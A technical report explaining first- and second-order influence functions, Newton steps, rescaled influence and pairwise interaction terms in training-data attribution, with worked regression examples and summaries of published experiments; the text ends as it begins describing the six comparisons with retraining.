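# Higher-order effects in training-data attribution and when they matter for predicting a model's behaviour

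## What training-data attribution predicts, and what "higher order" means

Training-data attribution means estimating how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on particular examples in its training data. This dependence is usually framed as a counterfactual, as how the model's outputs would change if someone deleted those examples and trained it again. Engineers use these estimates to choose training data and debug models, and some researchers would use them to decide how much to pay each data provider.

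Retraining without a group of examples directly measures the effect of removing them, but each group requires a separate training run. Ten examples form 1,023 possible groups, so retraining for every group is infeasible with a real dataset. Most methods instead use the existing model to give each training example one fixed score, then predict the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. That sum is a first-order approximation, and higher-order effects are the part of the actual effect that it leaves out.

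### Loss, gradient, Hessian and target

A model has parameters, a long list of numbers θ that training adjusts. For each training example i, a loss ℓ_i(θ) measures how badly the model does on that example. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Training searches for parameters that make the total loss small:

L(θ) = ℓ_1(θ) + ℓ_2(θ) + … + ℓ_n(θ)

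θ̂ denotes the parameters at the end of training. The target function f(θ) expresses the behaviour of interest as a single number, usually the loss on one query, such as a prompt with a given answer. The retraining effect of a group S of training examples is the value of f after training without S, minus its value at θ̂. If f is a query loss, a positive effect means the loss is higher without S, so those examples had helped the model on that query.

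The estimates need two kinds of derivative. A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each parameter: g_f for the target, g_i for the loss on example i, and g_S for the summed losses of the group S. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how each slope of the loss changes as each parameter moves. The loss surface is a steep-sided valley where the Hessian is large and flat where it is near zero.

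In this report, L is the sum of the training losses, and an example's score is the predicted change in f when that example is removed. Other papers use different conventions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) averages the losses and scores a text by the effect of adding it, so its formula has a minus sign and differs by a factor of n. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sums the losses but scores the effect of increasing an example's weight, which also flips the sign. It calls the target f an observable.

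### The influence function

Deleting a group is a jump from one dataset to another, and calculus deals in gradual changes. So let the group fade out. Let L_S be the sum of the losses in S, and for each t between 0 and 1 let θ(t) be the parameters that minimise

L(θ) − t·L_S(θ)

At t = 0, every example has its full weight and θ(0) = θ̂. At t = 1, the group has been removed and θ(1) is the retrained model.

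The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so all along this path ∇L(θ(t)) = t·∇L_S(θ(t)). Differentiate both sides with respect to t and set t to 0. The left side becomes H times the velocity of the parameters, and the right side becomes g_S. Solving for the velocity gives

u = H⁻¹g_S

If the parameters kept this initial velocity until t = 1, they would shift by u in total. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the target gives the predicted change in f:

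g_f·u = g_fᵀH⁻¹g_S

This is the influence function. It comes from 1970s robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Because g_S is the sum of the gradients of the examples in S, the prediction is the sum of one score per example, g_fᵀH⁻¹g_i.

Readers often stumble over the name "first-order" here, because H consists of second derivatives. The order refers to the data weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, put it in these terms: the fitted parameters are a function of the n weights on the n examples, and the influence function is the first-order Taylor series of that function. The Hessian enters only because the parameters sit at a minimum, and how far a minimum slides under a small push depends on how sharply the valley curves. According to Park, Georgiev and colleagues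 (2023), in *TRAK*, being first order in the weights is precisely equivalent to assuming additivity. (The converse needs a little care. Scores can be additive without being derivatives of anything, as when someone fits them to the results of many retrainings.)

### Carrying the expansion one order further

The derivation made two linear approximations, first of the path θ(t) and then of f along that path. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) clearly separates the two, which matters because each introduces a different error.

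Start with the path. Differentiating the condition ∇L(θ(t)) = t·∇L_S(θ(t)) a second time yields the acceleration of the parameters at t = 0. Half of it is the correction to the shift:

v = H⁻¹(H_S u − ½L'''[u,u])

Here H_S is the Hessian of the group's own loss L_S, and L'''[u,u] is the vector that results from applying the third derivatives of L to u twice. Now let f be curved as well, with Hessian H_f. To second order,

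change in f ≈ g_f·u + g_f·v + ½uᵀH_f u

This expression has three new terms, two of them inside v. The first, H_S u, accounts for the curvature that the group contributed to the loss. The influence function uses the Hessian of the full dataset, but the retrained model minimizes a loss without the group's curvature. With convex losses, this new loss is flatter, so the parameters tend to move further than u. (A Newton step, which replaces H with H − H_S, includes this effect to every order.) The second term, −½L'''[u,u], comes from the third derivatives of the loss and accounts for how the Hessian changes as the parameters move away from θ̂. The third, ½uᵀH_f u, comes from the curvature of the target f and accounts for how the slope of f changes over the same move.

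*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) gives a recursion for the parameter shift at every order, and its second-order formula contains both parts of v. The aim was to approximate cross-validation with less computation than repeated refitting. Most work on attribution has kept only one second-order term at a time. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) keeps the curvature from the removed examples and assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small. Heo and colleagues use u as the parameter shift and keep only the curvature of the target.

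A toy example shows why that choice needs care. A model with one parameter, θ, fits ten numbers, eight of them 0 and two of them 10, by minimizing squared error, ℓ_i(θ) = ½(θ − x_i)². Training returns the average, θ̂ = 2. If the target is θ itself, removing both 10s lowers it to 0, a change of −2. The influence function gives each 10 a score of −0.8, or −1.6 for the two. Accounting for the curvature lost with those two points adds −0.32, for a total estimate of −1.92. The other second-order terms are zero because squared error has no third derivative and this target has no curvature.

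If the target is instead the squared loss on a query whose correct value is 0, then f = ½θ². The true change is again −2, from a loss of 2 to a loss of 0. But the first-order prediction is −3.2, which is impossible because a loss of 2 cannot fall by more than 2. The departing curvature adds −0.64 and the curvature of the target adds +1.28, for a total of −2.56, which is closer but still impossible. Adding only the departing curvature gives −3.84, which is worse than no correction, while adding only the curvature of the target gives −1.92, which is better than the full second-order estimate. Because the terms can have opposite signs, a partial correction that does well in one experiment is weak evidence that the terms it omits are small.

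The division into orders depends on the route between the two datasets. Basu and colleagues raise the weights of the remaining examples as the group's weights fall, which keeps the total weight constant. This route ends at the same retrained model, but the average of the ten numbers changes linearly along it, so the first-order estimate of the change is exactly −2. The improvement comes from a factor of n/(n − k), where k is the number of examples removed, so an example's score is no longer fixed and depends on the size of the group it is removed with.

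Basu and colleagues point out that for one example among n, the first-order term shrinks like 1/n and the second-order term like 1/n². For a group of k examples, the second-order coefficient is of order (k/n)². The first-order formula is therefore usually safe for one document among a million, but not for a fifth of the data. These rates omit constants, which may be large. If a single unusual example supplies most of the curvature in some direction of parameter space, removing it changes the Hessian drastically in that direction, however big the dataset is.

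### Interactions between parameters and interactions between examples

"Higher-order interaction" has two meanings in this literature, and they come apart.

Kreer and colleagues describe higher-order interactions among parameters, meaning terms of the loss or the target in which several parameters act jointly. The influence function already accounts for the pairwise interactions in the loss, which are the off-diagonal entries of H. It omits the cubic and higher terms of the loss and everything beyond the linear terms of the target.

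An interaction between examples is the difference between a group's effect and the sum of its members' separate effects. In the ten-number example, removing one 10 lowers the average by 0.89, so two separate removals account for 1.78, but removing both lowers it by 2. The interaction is the remaining 0.22, and it arises because each remaining number has more weight in the average once the first 10 is gone. It can't come from parameters acting jointly, because the model has only one, or from terms beyond the quadratic, because the loss has none. Heo and colleagues point out more generally that additivity comes from the approximation and is not a property of the true retraining effect.

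H_S u is a double sum over the members of the group, with one entry H_iH⁻¹g_j for each ordered pair (i, j). Removing example i also removes its curvature, which changes the response to removing example j. The other two second-order terms are also double sums over pairs. In each sum, the entries with i = j involve a single example, so a method can include them in that example's score and remain additive. The entries with i ≠ j are the interactions, and no fixed list of scores can reproduce them for every group.

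A method can therefore be higher-order in one sense but not the other. The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues includes parameter terms of all orders in each example's score, but it is a first derivative with respect to the data weights, so the scores still add. Conversely, a least-squares regression has no parameter terms beyond the quadratic, but its examples still interact.

### Damping and EK-FAC

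All these formulas require H⁻¹, which often does not exist for a neural network. Large networks have many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, so the loss surface is flat in some directions and H has eigenvalues of zero. Training also tends to stop before reaching a minimum, at a point where H can have negative eigenvalues. The standard remedy is damping, which inverts H + λI instead of H, for a small positive λ. In a direction where H has eigenvalue σ, the inverse then multiplies the gradient by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ. With λ = 1, the multiplier barely changes in a steep direction with σ = 100, but it falls from 100 to about 1 in a flat direction with σ = 0.01. Kreer and colleagues note that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared distance from the trained parameters. A damped score therefore describes how the model would change while staying near its trained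 parameters, a restriction that does not apply when retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues treat influence functions for networks as approximating this more local response, in which the outputs on the training data must also stay close to what they were. They expect the method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training.

The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Grosse and colleagues scaled to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, approximates the Hessian with much smaller matrices. It starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of H that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and so never has negative eigenvalues. It ignores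 all entries that link different layers. Within a layer, the gradient for the weights is the product of two vectors, the incoming activations and the gradient at the layer's outputs, and EK-FAC treats the two as statistically independent. The million-by-million block then factors into two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, whose eigenvectors take little compute to find. The "eigenvalue correction" keeps those eigenvectors but re-measures how large the gradients are along each of them. To apply the damped inverse, the algorithm rotates a gradient into these directions, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates back. It does this once per query and then needs only a dot product with each training gradient. Grosse and colleagues applied it to the multilayer-perceptron weights of their language models and held the attention weights fixed.

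Kreer and colleagues argue that the factorisation introduces a structural error that fitting it on more data cannot remove. This error is part of the first-order term. When EK-FAC scores disagree with retraining, the difference may come from the damping, the factorisation or the missing higher-order terms, and a single comparison cannot separate these causes.

### What the linear datamodeling score can detect

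Researchers mostly judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. For a given query, the experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data, each the same fraction of the whole, then trains a model on each subset and records the target. The attribution method predicts the target for each subset by summing the scores of the examples kept. Summing over the examples removed and flipping the sign gives the same ranking. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the recorded and predicted values, which compares only their rank orders, averaged over queries. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable estimate.

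LDS depends only on ranks, so an additive method can score very well while getting the magnitudes badly wrong. In the example of the ten numbers, with the average as the target, the true change is always the first-order prediction times n/(n − k). On subsets of half the data, every prediction is too small by a factor of two, but the LDS is 1. Interactions between examples are present in every subset, but they scale all the effects equally and so don't change their order. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern with real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. First-order predictions for groups correlated surprisingly well with the actual effects, even where the absolute and relative errors were large. Their analysis also shows that this correlation need not hold in general.

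If one method has a higher LDS than another, its additive scores rank subsets better, but the difference doesn't measure the size of the interactions that both methods omit. The gap between a method's LDS and a perfect score doesn't measure it either, because random variation between training runs and errors in the scores also lower the correlation.

The LDS is a rank correlation, however, so it can also be computed for methods that combine examples in ways other than summing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. They criticise summation for missing interactions within a group, and their method, AirRep, weights each example by its relevance to the query relative to the rest of the group. With a language model of half a billion parameters, AirRep reached an average LDS of 26.2 over four instruction-tuning datasets,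 on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, against 18.5 for the best gradient-based method. But AirRep also learns its representation of each example from retraining results, so the weighting may explain little of the gain.

Random subsets also rarely leave out every copy of a repeated fact. Suppose a fact appears in ten near-identical documents, any one of which is enough to teach it, so the model fails to learn it only when all ten are missing. A random half of the data omits all ten about one time in a thousand, so 500 retrained models will more likely than not include no such case, and an LDS computed from them will hardly depend on whether a method predicts the effect of removing all ten.

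## Removing groups of examples from regression models

The first-order formula is easiest to check on regression models. Retraining takes seconds, and a strictly convex loss has only one minimum, so the retraining effect has one definite value. In the example of the ten numbers, every group of a given size needed the same correction, n/(n − k), so the influence function misjudged the size of the effects but ranked them correctly. In a regression, the correction also depends on the inputs of the removed examples, so groups of the same size can need different corrections and the influence function can rank them wrongly.

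### Two groups that trade places

In this example, we fit the model y = wx, whose only parameter is the slope w, to ten points by least squares, with ℓ_i(w) = ½(y_i − wx_i)². Two points lie at (2, 2) and form group A, two lie at (1, 2) and form group B, and the other six lie at (1, 0). The fitted slope is Σxy/Σx² = 12/16 = 0.75. Each loss has second derivative x_i², so the Hessian of the summed loss is H = Σx² = 16. The target is the slope itself.

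The gradient of an example's loss is −x_i times its residual, the vertical distance from the line up to the point. The points in A each lie 0.5 above the line and have a gradient of −1, while those in B each lie 1.25 above it and have a gradient of −1.25. Dividing each group's total gradient by 16 gives predicted shifts in the slope of −0.125 for A and −0.156 for B, so removing B appears to lower the slope more.

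Retraining reverses the ranking. Without A the slope falls to 4/8 = 0.5, and without B it falls only to 8/14 = 0.571.

| Estimate | Shift without A | Shift without B | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.125 | −0.156 | B |
| Second order | −0.188 | −0.176 | A |
| Newton step | −0.250 | −0.179 | A |
| Retraining | −0.250 | −0.179 | A |

The points in A lie twice as far from the origin as the others, so they supply 8 of the 16 units of curvature. Once they are gone, the remaining points resist a change in slope only half as strongly, and the slope moves twice as far as the influence function predicts. Removing B takes away only 2 units. If u is the influence function's predicted shift and H_S is the group's curvature, the true shift is

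u/(1 − H_S/H) = u·(1 + H_S/H + (H_S/H)² + …)

The influence function keeps only the first term of the series, 1, and the second-order estimate adds H_S/H. The Newton step divides by H − H_S, which sums the whole series, and it is exact here because the third derivative of squared error is zero. For A, the ratio H_S/H is ½ and the series converges slowly to 2, so the second-order estimate recovers only three quarters of the effect. For B, the ratio is ⅛, and the second-order estimate recovers nearly all of it.

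An example's leverage is its share of the curvature in its own direction. In least squares it is h_i = x_iᵀH⁻¹x_i, and in logistic regression it is the same expression times ŷ_i(1 − ŷ_i), where ŷ_i is the predicted probability. Leverage runs from 0 to 1. Without regularisation, the leverages sum to the number of parameters d, so the average is d/n. Here each point in A has a leverage of 0.25 and each of the other eight has 0.0625.

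A high-leverage example often has a small gradient, because it pulls the fitted line towards itself and ends up with a small residual. This effect becomes extreme when a model has about as many parameters as examples. Suppose that a single example at (1, 1) is the only evidence about the slope, and that training adds a weak penalty of ½·0.01·w². The fitted slope is 0.990, and removing the example reduces it to 0. But the model fits the example almost perfectly, so the example's gradient is almost zero, and the influence function predicts a fall of only 0.0098, which is too small by a factor of about 100. The example's leverage h_i is 0.990, and dividing the prediction by 1 − h_i gives the correct fall.

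With several parameters, the ratio H_S/H becomes the matrix H⁻¹H_S. The correction can then change the direction of the parameter shift as well as lengthen it, so the effect on a particular target may grow, shrink or change sign.

### Real datasets mostly keep the order

Koh and colleagues looked for failures like this one. They fitted logistic regressions (softmax regressions for more than two classes) to five datasets: hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, Enron spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits from MNIST, and text about chemicals and diseases. The training sets held between 1,800 and 55,000 examples. From each training set, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the data. They included some random groups, but chose most groups to make the approximation as bad as possible. Some of these shared a feature value, some formed clusters, and some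 consisted of examples that all pushed the same test prediction in the same direction.

They then retrained without each group and recorded the model's prediction on a test example, the loss on that example, and the loss on the removed examples. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 on every dataset and target. The predicted effects were nearly always too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss, where the curvature of the target works in the opposite direction.

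Part of this agreement may come from group size alone. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and removing a larger group will usually have both a larger predicted effect and a larger actual effect. Groups that arise naturally gave more mixed results. When Koh and colleagues grouped a language-inference dataset by the crowdworker who wrote each example, the correlation fell to between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. When they grouped the chemical–disease data by the rule that produced each label, the correlation was 1 to the reported precision.

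They also computed the Newton step for four of the five main datasets. It nearly matched retraining on three of them and was somewhat worse on the diabetes data. The Newton step accounts for how removing the group changes the curvature but ignores third derivatives, so most of the influence function's error came from leaving out that change in curvature.

For a group of k identical examples, each with leverage h, Koh and colleagues prove that the Newton step equals the influence function's prediction multiplied by 1/(1 − kh). Their proof concerns classifiers, but the algebra is the same for least squares and gives the factors of 2 and 8/7 for groups A and B. The factor is large when few of the remaining examples lie in the direction of the removed ones. In synthetic data, they made the correlation between the two estimates low by varying this factor from group to group. When they chose the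 groups more adversarially, the estimates had opposite signs.

A regularisation penalty of strength λ limits the factor for identical examples to 1 + σ_max/λ, where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the unpenalised Hessian. In the real datasets, λ was so small that this limit allowed far more variation than appeared in the results. The study left the reason for this gap as an open question.

### Adding the group's curvature

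Basu and colleagues added a second-order term to the prediction to account for the group's curvature. Because they raise the weights of the remaining examples as the group's weights fall, their correction depends on how the average curvature inside the group compares with the average over the whole dataset. In the ten-point regression, the average curvature per point is 4 in A, 1 in B and 1.6 overall. Their first-order estimates are −0.156 for A and −0.195 for B, still in the wrong order. Adding the second-order term changes the estimates to −0.215 for A and −0.177 for B, which correctly gives A the larger effect.

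They tested the formula with logistic regression on MNIST and on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points with five features. The groups held between 1.6% and 60% of the data, and the tests mainly predicted how removing a group would affect the loss on a misclassified test example. They scored the predictions by their Pearson correlation with the actual effects, which is highest when the two lie on a straight line. For MNIST groups drawn from a single class, the second-order term raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. For random groups, it made little difference when the groups were small, but it almost always raised the correlation by more than 40% once they exceeded 36% of the data.

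At a fixed group size, the factor n/(n − k) cannot affect the correlation, so these gains must come from differences in curvature between groups of the same size, which reverse the ranking of A and B. The gains also suggest that the high correlations across mixed group sizes hid some error within each size.

The second-order formula adds a modest amount of computation, one extra product of the Hessian with a vector for each group, which software can compute without storing the Hessian. A bigger drawback is that scores are no longer additive. Additive scores can simply be sorted to find the most influential group of 100 examples, but with pairwise terms the best group depends on which examples go together, so Basu and colleagues replaced sorting with an approximate quadratic optimisation. On synthetic data, the optimised groups had more influence than the sorted ones. But they measured that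 influence with the second-order formula itself, so the comparison shows that the optimiser worked, not whether the optimised groups would also have more influence if the model were retrained without them.

### Rescaling each example

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed a correction that keeps the scores additive. They compute a separate Newton step for each example, as if it were the only one to go, and add these up:

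predicted shift = Σ (H − H_i)⁻¹g_i, summed over the examples i in the group

In linear and logistic regression, each term is the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − h_i. Given the inverse Hessian, computing h_i takes one matrix-vector product, which added negligible running time in the experiments.

The rescaled score accounts, to every order, for the curvature lost when an example is removed, but not for the curvature lost when the rest of its group is removed. The correction divides −0.125 by 0.75 for A and −0.156 by 0.9375 for B. Both results are exactly −1/6, so rescaling replaces the wrong ranking with a tie instead of the right ranking. The remaining error comes from an interaction between examples. Removing one point of A raises the leverage of the other from 1/4 to 1/3, and no fixed score for each example can include that change.

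Their theorem shows that, despite this omission, the rescaled estimate stays close to the full Newton step if the curvatures of different examples barely overlap, meaning that H_i^½H⁻¹H_j^½ is small for every pair i ≠ j. Duplicates are the worst case. In A, the overlap between the two points is 0.25, as large as the leverage of either one. Overlap tends to be smaller in high-dimensional data because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For least squares with random Gaussian inputs, an informal calculation by Rubinstein and Hopkins suggests that the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step as long as the group is much smaller than n/√d.

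They compared the estimates with the results of refitting on five binary classification tasks involving images, emails and sounds. The models were logistic regressions with 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples, and the groups held 0.1% to 5% of the data. In plots of predicted against actual effects, the rescaled estimates and the Newton steps lie close to the diagonal in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimate the effects. The sound dataset was harder, and the rescaled estimates were visibly inaccurate there. The paper reports no correlation coefficients for these comparisons.

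Two further experiments fit the leverage explanation. With 512 features computed from film reviews, the two methods agreed when there were many more reviews than features, and the ordinary influence function became less accurate as Rubinstein and Hopkins discarded reviews. With the dog and fish images, where there are more features than examples, the methods agreed only under strong regularisation. The regularisation penalty adds curvature to the Hessian that remains whichever examples are removed, so a strong penalty lowers every example's leverage.

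They also tried a simple form of data poisoning, adding a test image of a vehicle to the training set with the wrong label. Influence functions tended to underestimate how much removing the poisoned image would change the model's output on that image, while the rescaled version came much closer. Someone who screens a dataset with ordinary influence scores could therefore overlook an example because the model has already fitted it.

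The rescaling factors partly answer the question that Koh and colleagues left open. The factor 1/(1 − h_i) is never below 1, which explains why influence functions usually predict effects that are too small. If most examples have similar factors, all the predictions are too small by a similar proportion, so the ranking of the groups is preserved. But this depends on the data. On a cat-versus-dog dataset, the relation between predicted and actual effects varied greatly with how the groups were chosen, and the influence function ranked groups wrongly while the rescaled version remained accurate. Even when leverages are similar, the groups must also have a similar degree of overlap among their members. Otherwise, groups with many near-duplicates will have larger effects than their scores predict.

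### How fast the errors grow

Until recently, proofs that the Newton step is accurate required the loss to have some minimum curvature at every parameter setting. Logistic regression does not meet this condition, because its curvature falls exponentially towards zero as the parameters grow and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. A regularisation penalty guarantees a minimum curvature of λ, but the error bounds then scale as 1/λ³. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) substituted a typical value of λ, about d/n, and found that such a bound scales as k²n/d². The bound therefore gets looser with more data, although the approximation itself gets more accurate.

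Their own theorem needs conditions only near the Newton estimate. It assumes that the loss on the remaining data, L − L_S, has curvature of at least 1/C everywhere within a distance r of the estimate. It also assumes that the Hessian of this loss changes so little along the straight line from the trained parameters to the estimate that the gradient at the estimate is at most c. If cC is smaller than r, the loss has a local minimum within a distance cC of the estimate.

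If the Hessian were constant, the Newton step would land exactly on the minimum, so the leftover gradient c comes entirely from changes in the Hessian along the step. In any direction away from the estimate, the slope of the loss increases at a rate of at least 1/C. Beyond a distance of cC, this increase outweighs the leftover gradient and the loss rises with distance, so the lowest point must lie within cC of the estimate. When the loss is convex, that point is the retrained model.

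To turn these conditions into rates, Rubinstein and Hopkins applied them to logistic regression with independent Gaussian features, assuming that the group size k and the number of parameters d are both much smaller than √n. For a random group, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

- the distance between the Newton step and the retrained model scales as kd/n²
- the distance between the Newton step and the influence function's estimate scales as (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n²

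Dividing the second rate by the first gives √(d/k) + √(k/d). When d is much larger than k, the second term is negligible, so the Newton step's advantage grows like √(d/k).

With n = 100 million, d = 1,000, k = 10 and every omitted constant set to 1, the Newton step's error is 10,000/10¹⁶ = 10⁻¹², and the gap between the Newton step and influence function estimates is (1,000 + 100,000)/10¹⁶, or about 10⁻¹¹. Nearly all of this gap is error in the influence function, because the Newton step's error is so much smaller. The influence function's error is therefore about ten times the Newton step's. Removing only one example raises this ratio to about 32.

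The Newton step is about ten times more accurate than the influence function, but both errors are tiny compared with the effect they estimate. The gradients in a random group point in many directions and partly cancel, so removing the group shifts the parameters by roughly √(kd)/n, which is 10⁻⁶ in this case. The influence function's estimate of that shift is off by about one part in 100,000, and the Newton step's by about one part in a million. Either method would rank two groups correctly unless their effects were almost equal. More generally, the relative error of the influence function is about (k + d)/n, the fraction of the data removed plus the average leverage. The error becomes serious when d approaches n, which is well outside the range that the theorem covers.

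Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the behaviour to change abruptly at the edge of that range, and their experiments support this. In one, they drew 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 features, so d was twice √n, and the Newton step was still substantially more accurate than the influence function. The same was true of a classifier for film reviews.

These experiments also exposed a weakness of the rescaled scores. When k is much larger than d, most of the influence function's error comes from the fraction of the data removed, which individual leverages don't capture. Multiplying the rescaled prediction by n/(n − k) corrects for this, and Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, for random groups, the result is about as accurate as a Newton step. But the factor can't change the ranking of groups of the same size. In the ten-point regression, it turns a tie at −0.167 into a tie at −0.208.

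For the worst group of a given size, the Newton step's error scales as (k² + kd)/n² and its gap from the influence function as (k² + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n². The Newton step's advantage is again about √(d/k) when d is much larger than k, but it disappears from the rates when k is larger than d. Worst-case groups matter because people searching for influential data look for extreme groups. However, all these results concern the distance between parameter vectors. A particular query might be very sensitive to parameter changes in the direction of the error or hardly sensitive at all, so the rates alone do not determine whether the ranking of groups for that query changes.

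### From convex models to deep networks

The convex results apply directly when someone freezes a pretrained network and trains only a final logistic layer. Most of the experiments on rescaled influence functions use this setup, with features from image, text and audio networks. But the frozen layers do not change when an example is removed from the training set, so these experiments cannot show how training data affects the features.

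There is much less evidence that additive scores rank groups correctly when the whole network is trainable. In Sun and colleagues' language-model tests, LoGra, an influence-function method that compresses the gradients, was the best additive gradient method on average. Its linear datamodeling scores ranged from 12.4 to 26.8 across datasets, equivalent to rank correlations of about 0.12 to 0.27. These are not directly comparable with the figures of 0.89 and above for regression. Koh and colleagues chose groups with large effects and widely varying sizes, whereas the language-model tests used random subsets of equal size, whose effects differ so little that chance variation between training runs can hide the differences. Even so, the regression results give no reason to assume that additive scores will rank groups well in a language model.

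The low scores do not show that missing second-order terms caused them. Sun and colleagues argue that higher-order influence amounts to weighting the examples in a group, much as AirRep does. But AirRep is also trained on retraining results, so its higher scores do not isolate the effect of missing curvature.

Basu and colleagues made a more direct test. They trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST, removed random and coherent groups of examples, and compared the first- and second-order estimates with the results of retraining. Both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the actual effects. The second-order term helped only marginally. This is a poor result for influence functions, but it's weak evidence against the second-order term in particular, because a correction can't help much when the first-order estimate is already unrelated to the actual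 effects.

The first-order estimate may fail for a neural network because the network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues and because retraining from scratch may lead to a different minimum. Rubinstein and Hopkins's local theorem extends to non-convex losses, but in that case it guarantees only that some local minimum lies near the Newton estimate, not that the training algorithm will find it. Continuing to train the existing network on the remaining examples would match the theorem more closely than retraining from random parameters.

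Damping can also make an example's estimated leverage too low. In the regression experiments, the penalty λ was part of the training loss, so it reduced the examples' actual leverage as well as their estimated leverage. In a network, λ may appear only in the attribution formula. Basu and colleagues used λ = 0.01. If the loss has a curvature of 0.01 in some direction of parameter space, all of it from one example, removing that example leaves the direction flat, so its true leverage is 1 and the correction factor has no upper limit. With damping, its estimated leverage is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5, and a full Newton step would only double the first-order estimate.

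## Redundant and complementary examples: adding a pairwise term

The corrections for regression models improved the estimate of how far the parameters move when a group leaves the training set, but they did not change how the influence function converts that shift into a change in the target. It still treats the target as a linear function of the parameters. A query loss usually curves upwards, so two shifts in the same direction change it by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Heo and colleagues build an estimator that accounts for this curvature and use it to distinguish training examples that repeat each other from those that complement each other.

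### One number for each pair

Their estimate of the effect of removing a group is

g_f·u + ½uᵀH_f u

The shift u is the sum of one shift per example, u_i = H⁻¹g_i, so the second term splits into a sum over pairs:

uᵀH_f u = Σ κ(a, b), where κ(a, b) = u_aᵀH_f u_b

The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of different examples appears twice. With the factor of ½, each such pair contributes κ(a, b) and each single example contributes ½κ(a, a).

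If the target curves upwards in every direction, κ measures how similarly two examples act on it. It is positive when their shifts point the same way, near zero when the shifts are unrelated, and negative when they oppose each other. The ten-point regression has two points at (2, 2) in group A, two at (1, 2) in group B and six at (1, 0). If the query is a test point at (1, 0), its loss is ½w², where w is the slope. This loss has a curvature of 1, so κ is the product of the two shifts in the slope. Removing a point of A shifts the slope by −0.063 and removing a point of B shifts it by −0.078, which gives κ = 0.0049. Removing one of the six points at (1, 0) shifts the slope by +0.047, so its κ with a point of A is −0.0029.

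A positive κ indicates redundancy. Suppose two examples both help the model on a query and pull the parameters in the same direction. Removing one moves the model to a steeper part of the query's loss, so removing the other then raises that loss more than removing it alone would. When both are added instead, the second brings less improvement than the first. The formula covers both cases because adding a group reverses the sign of u, which flips the first-order term but leaves the quadratic term unchanged.

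### Why the labels decide the sign

For logistic regression, κ has a closed form. The gradient of an example's loss is (σ_i − y_i)x_i, where σ_i is the predicted probability of class 1 and y_i is the label, 0 or 1. Substituting this into the definition gives

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) · x_aᵀMx_b, where M = H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹

The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are in the directions that affect the target. The other two are the prediction errors, which are negative for examples labelled 1 and positive for examples labelled 0. For similar inputs, κ is therefore positive when the labels agree and negative when they differ. If the model gives both examples a probability of 0.7 and both are labelled 1, the product of the errors is (−0.3)² = 0.09. If one is labelled 0, the product is −0.3 × 0.7 = −0.21.

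Heo and colleagues connect this result to two familiar principles of supervised learning: similar examples from the same class provide overlapping evidence, and similar examples from different classes complement each other because together they shape the decision boundary. The formula supports the first principle better than the second. If two identical inputs have opposite labels and each has a predicted probability of 0.5, their shifts cancel exactly, so adding both leaves the estimate at zero. Here κ is negative only because the cancellation avoids the curvature penalty that each example would have incurred alone. By this measure, a mislabelled duplicate and the correct original are complementary, just like an informative pair at a class boundary.

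The prediction errors also limit what κ can detect. If two near-duplicates have the label 1 and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the product of their errors is 0.0001. A first-order score contains one such error and κ contains two, so with a fixed amount of damping κ shrinks faster than the score as the fit improves. If a network has learnt a fact well from ten copies, κ would show almost no interaction among them, even though the network may need at least one copy to learn the fact.

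The same factorisation holds for a deep classifier, with the gradient of the network's output replacing the input x. With more than two classes, the errors become vectors, and the rule about labels holds when similar examples also have similar output gradients and the predictions lean towards the true classes. When Heo and colleagues averaged κ over pairs of classes in three image datasets, the averages were highest for pairs within one class and lowest for visually similar examples of different classes. This confirms that κ behaves in networks as expected from the algebra, but they did not compare κ with interactions measured by retraining.

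### Six comparisons with retraining

For that comparison, Heo and colleagues used six combinations of dataset and model. They tested logistic regression on MNIST; a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets (concrete strength and Parkinson's symptoms); and a ResNet-9 image network on CIFAR-10.

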